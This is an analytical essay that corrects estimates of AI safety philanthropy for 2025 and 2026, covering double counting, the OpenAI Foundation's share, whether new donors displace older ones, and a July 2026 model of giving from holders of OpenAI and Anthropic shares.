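Several forecasts for 2026 overlap. Moskovitz took on $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Either sum could also be part of Coefficient's $1 billion. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the same Lightcone round. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 to spend over three years, so money counted as a Coefficient grant in 2025 may be counted again in 2026 when BlueDot grants it to others.

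The lower end of the corrected column removes these overlaps and assumes that Longview and Macroscopic give no more than they did in 2025. For AISTOF, it uses the $25 million estimated in Trace, Manifund's database. Schmidt Sciences falls to about $6 million because by November it had announced no winners from its three 2026 calls. That $6 million is its second round of awards, which university announcements date to early 2026.

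### Correcting the total for 2025

The corrections for 2025 are smaller. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manifund's rows | 566.2 | 566.2 |
| Remove Coefficient's work on other risks | −58.0 | 0 |
| Remove the Survival and Flourishing Fund's other causes | −3.2 | 0 |
| Remove AISTOF grants made through Manifund | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Add the AI Safety Fund | +5.0 | +5.0 |
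| Remove Schmidt's and Tallinn's share of that fund | −1.5 | 0 |
| Add the Future of Life Institute | +7.1 | +7.1 |
| **All outside grants** | **513.8** | **576.5** |
| Remove AI companies' money | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| **Without AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation** | **510.3** | **574.5** |

The largest correction replaces Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient with $351 million, the amount Coefficient says it committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. The AI fund's public list totals $324 million but omits some large grants, so $351 million is the better low estimate. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the low column assumes that about 91% of its money went to AI, the share McAleese's estimate implies for 2023.

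The AI Safety Fund's money counts when researchers receive it, which puts at most $2 million in 2024 and about $5 million in 2025. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026, so the remaining $3 million or so should count only once the Frontier Model Forum grants it.

Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn contributed to the fund, but nobody has published how much. If each of the four companies gave $1 million, as OpenAI's non-profit did in 2024, and the four other backers split the remaining $6 million equally, Schmidt and Tallinn together would have supplied 30% of the fund, or $1.5 million of the 2025 grants.

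Whether to subtract the gifts to the AI Safety Fund depends on where the other figures come from. Manifund's $10 million figure for Schmidt Sciences covers only the foundation's first 27 projects, and its row for the Survival and Flourishing Fund covers only that fund's recommendations. Neither appears to include the gifts, so they shouldn't be subtracted from a total built from those rows. But Trace also includes Tallinn's personal donations, so the gifts might have to be subtracted from a total built from Trace.

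Counting by recipient creates the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the safety research group's main backers in 2025 as Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to the funders' own totals would count most of it twice.

The OpenAI Foundation's total of zero for 2025 looks right to within $1 million. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* confirms that the $40.5 million it granted in December 2025 went to community organisations.

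The 2025 total needs no correction for credits because Manifund's figures leave them out. Schmidt Sciences arranged free model access from OpenAI and computing from the Center for AI Safety for its first grantees, in addition to the $10 million. The risk of counting credits as cash is greater in 2026. NVIDIA has committed computing to British research with a headline value of $250 million, the same amount Manifund forecasts for the OpenAI Foundation. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research, but its awards can include API costs and time with those experts. Its fund should also stay out of the total until Mercor reports the cash separately.

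Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund together gave about $15 million in 2025, or 2.6% to 2.9% of all outside grants, so even a large error in either funder's figure would hardly affect the year's total. Most of the uncertainty comes from Coefficient, which supplied about 70% of the money.

The company-side figures are also incomplete. Anthropic and Amazon backed the Alignment Project in 2025 without disclosing their amounts. Astralis deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but Manifund has no figure for how much of that fell in calendar 2025. Including the missing amounts would raise the first total. Astralis's funding would also raise the second, because Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

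### How large is the OpenAI Foundation's share in 2026?

Manifund's estimate of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation is 13.5% of the total it expects for 2026. The estimate assumes that the foundation will nearly double the $130 million in AI resilience grants it was finalising in June, and that all the money will address severe risks. The second assumption is hard to defend, because one of the programme's four areas is AI's effects on young people.

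Zaremba has not said how the Foundation will divide the money. If each area gets a quarter, the amounts relevant to catastrophic risk are:

| Areas counted | Out of $130 million | Out of $250 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model safety only (25%) | $33 million | $63 million |
| Model safety and biosecurity (50%) | $65 million | $125 million |
| Model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity (75%) | $98 million | $188 million |

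If every other funder meets its forecast, the OpenAI Foundation's share of the total is between 2% and 10%. If the others give at the low end of their ranges, its share is between 3% and 15%. The original 14% is therefore possible, but only with a broad definition, a large second batch of grants, and other funders giving near the low end of their ranges.

The share is even smaller if the total counts only money already paid. According to a September Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund, the Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The Foundation counts approved agreements, not payments, towards its $1 billion goal. If AI resilience received cash in proportion to its $130 million of commitments, it had received about $32 million by then. Of that, $8–24 million would have been for catastrophic risk, at most about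 2% of the year's total.

That calculation is crude because some programmes may pay faster than others. SecureBio's grant alone is worth $17.2 million, and the Foundation had not published a list of AI resilience grants by November. But the difference between $8 million and $188 million comes from one funder in one year, and most of it would disappear if the Foundation published recipients, amounts and payment dates.

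Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports a smaller contribution from OpenAI itself to the Alignment Project, which has no row in Manifund's table. The upper total for 2026 includes the full $7.5 million, assuming OpenAI pays it within the year.

### Does the new money add to what others give?

New money is additional only if researchers end up with more than they would otherwise have had. Suppose a biosecurity group needs $10 million, and Coefficient would have paid all of it. If the OpenAI Foundation pays $6 million and Coefficient pays the other $4 million, the group is no better off. AI safety as a field gains only if Coefficient spends the $6 million it saved on other AI safety work. Coefficient funds about a dozen causes, so it might spend the money elsewhere.

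Readers can't tell from a yearly total which of these outcomes occurred. If Coefficient moves the $6 million to global health, the total stays at $10 million, but the line for the OpenAI Foundation still shows $6 million of apparently new money.

No published study seems to have measured this effect in AI safety, but older donors are increasing their giving. Manifund expects Coefficient's giving to more than double in 2026. That increase accounts for 46% of the growth in Manifund's table, compared with 19% for the OpenAI Foundation. A large retreat by older donors is therefore unlikely so far. However, they might have given even more without the Foundation, and rapid progress in AI may be pushing all donors to give at once.

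The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025, when Tallinn was its only funder. In 2026 Moskovitz joined with $29 million and Tallinn still funded $34.1 million, so almost all of Moskovitz's money added to Tallinn's giving. It may not have added to Moskovitz's own giving, because he might otherwise have given the money through Coefficient. Neither man's gift is company money, so the case shows only that a large new donor doesn't necessarily displace an existing one.

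Some donors make part of their giving depend on what others give. Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that others matched it. He has also promised at least $5 million for a prize to get AI laboratories to inspect one another's safety, plus up to $5 million more at one dollar for every two from other funders. A company-linked donor that met such a condition would bring in independent money as well as its own.

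Displacement can also happen when a new funder hires an older funder's staff, because experienced grantmakers are scarce and losing them may slow the older funder's grants. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor and had missed its own summer dates for two sets of awards. The delay may have other causes, and a wait of a few months does not mean that Schmidt Sciences will give less.

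Some funders have cut back for reasons unrelated to new funders. The Long-Term Future Fund's giving fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, when the OpenAI Foundation was giving almost nothing to AI safety. The fund's outgoing managers blamed its closure partly on institutional friction.

Coefficient Giving has argued for more funders and is trying to recruit some. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder that advertises such sums may be short of good organisations to support. If so, the OpenAI Foundation's money will add most where it creates new groups or pays for work Coefficient avoids, and least where it takes over grants Coefficient would have renewed. Both funders could make this easier to judge by disclosing when they reduced or declined a grant because the other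 had paid.

### The July 2026 inflow model

Additionality will matter more if the holders of OpenAI and Anthropic shares start giving on a large scale. Chuzeville modelled this giving in July 2026, starting from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets for all causes. One speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought the assets might be closer to $400 billion. Chuzeville mostly accepts estimates of this size and asks how much would reach Chuzeville's category of strict AI safety.

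The calculation has four steps:

1. **Assets.** The base case gives the OpenAI Foundation $221.5 billion, Anthropic's founders $78.3 billion and Anthropic's employees $10.9 billion. Only the first two enter the main result.
2. **Sale of shares.** Owners can give away only what they can turn into cash. The model assumes that this becomes much easier for both groups in 2028.
3. **Payout.** Donors then spend part of the available money each year and keep the rest.
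4. **Share for safety.** Most of that spending goes to health, education and other causes, and the remainder to strict AI safety.

At the end of the model, the founders give about $3.68 billion a year and the OpenAI Foundation about $3.17 billion, for a total of $6.84 billion (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The founders give 4.7% of their assets each year and the Foundation gives 1.4%, so a dollar of the founders' wealth produces over three times as much AI safety money as a dollar of the Foundation's.

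Several combinations of assumptions could produce the Foundation's figure of $3.17 billion. As an illustration, it could sell half its stake, pay out 10% of the proceeds each year and give just under 29% of that to AI safety. The figure is about 24 times the AI resilience grants announced in June 2026, and three times what the Foundation planned to spend on all its programmes in a year.

Funding in the base case rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly flat until 2035. Nearly all the increase comes from the second step, because both groups become able to sell in the same year. Changing the founders' stake in Anthropic by one percentage point changes annual AI safety funding by $326 million, all else equal.

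Share prices and sale dates have both changed since July. The model's figure for the OpenAI Foundation matches a 26% stake at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports a valuation of $1.25 trillion in the autumn. At that valuation, the same stake would be worth $325 billion, or somewhat less if new investors' shares have diluted it. The Anthropic founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the company's listing price. Using both figures in the model, with its other assumptions unchanged, would raise the 2028 total to nearly $10 billion.

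But prices can fall before anyone sells. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI postponed its listing and cut its fundraising target after AI shares slumped. In early November investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2–1.3 trillion for Anthropic, up to a fifth below the $1.5 trillion they had expected. OpenAI's listing could still come in 2027, which would fit the model. If it slipped past 2028, only the founders' $3.68 billion would arrive on time.

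Chuzeville also estimates that the field could responsibly use $0.92 billion in 2028, so most of the new money would have to wait or go towards training people and building organisations. Unused money reaches about $20 billion by 2032, and the field can absorb the full yearly amount only from 2033. These limits look low compared with Manifund's table, in which funders expect to give about twice the 2028 limit in 2026 alone. Either Chuzeville's definition of AI safety is much narrower than Manifund's, or donors are already giving more than the field can responsibly use by Chuzeville's estimate.

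The baseline has the same mismatch. Chuzeville puts funding for 2025 at $220 million, 39% of Manifund's $566 million, and does not break the figure down. A stricter definition must explain part of the gap, but leaving out Coefficient's fund for general catastrophic risks would not explain all of it, because Coefficient's AI fund alone lists $324 million, more than Chuzeville's total.

Two other differences could account for the rest. Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF publish few itemised grants, so a count based on public lists could miss most of their combined $105 million. Manifund also counts large grants in full when funders make them, while a model of yearly spending might spread them out. BlueDot's three-year grant of $25.6 million, for example, would add $8.5 million to each year. Removing those three funders and the general fund leaves $376 million. If that money paid for an average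 of 1.7 years of work, yearly spending would be $0.22 billion. This explanation of the number is a guess, though each adjustment is plausible.

The low baseline makes the coming increase look larger. Chuzeville calculates that funding in 2028 would be 31 times the 2025 level, but it would be 12 times Manifund's sum for 2025. The rise between 2027 and 2028 also looks larger because the main result covers only the two new sources and appears to leave out Coefficient, Tallinn and everyone else. If the older donors gave $1.6 billion in both 2027 and 2028, the amount Manifund expects from them in 2026, total funding would roughly quadruple from about $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, compared with nearly seventeenfold growth in the model.
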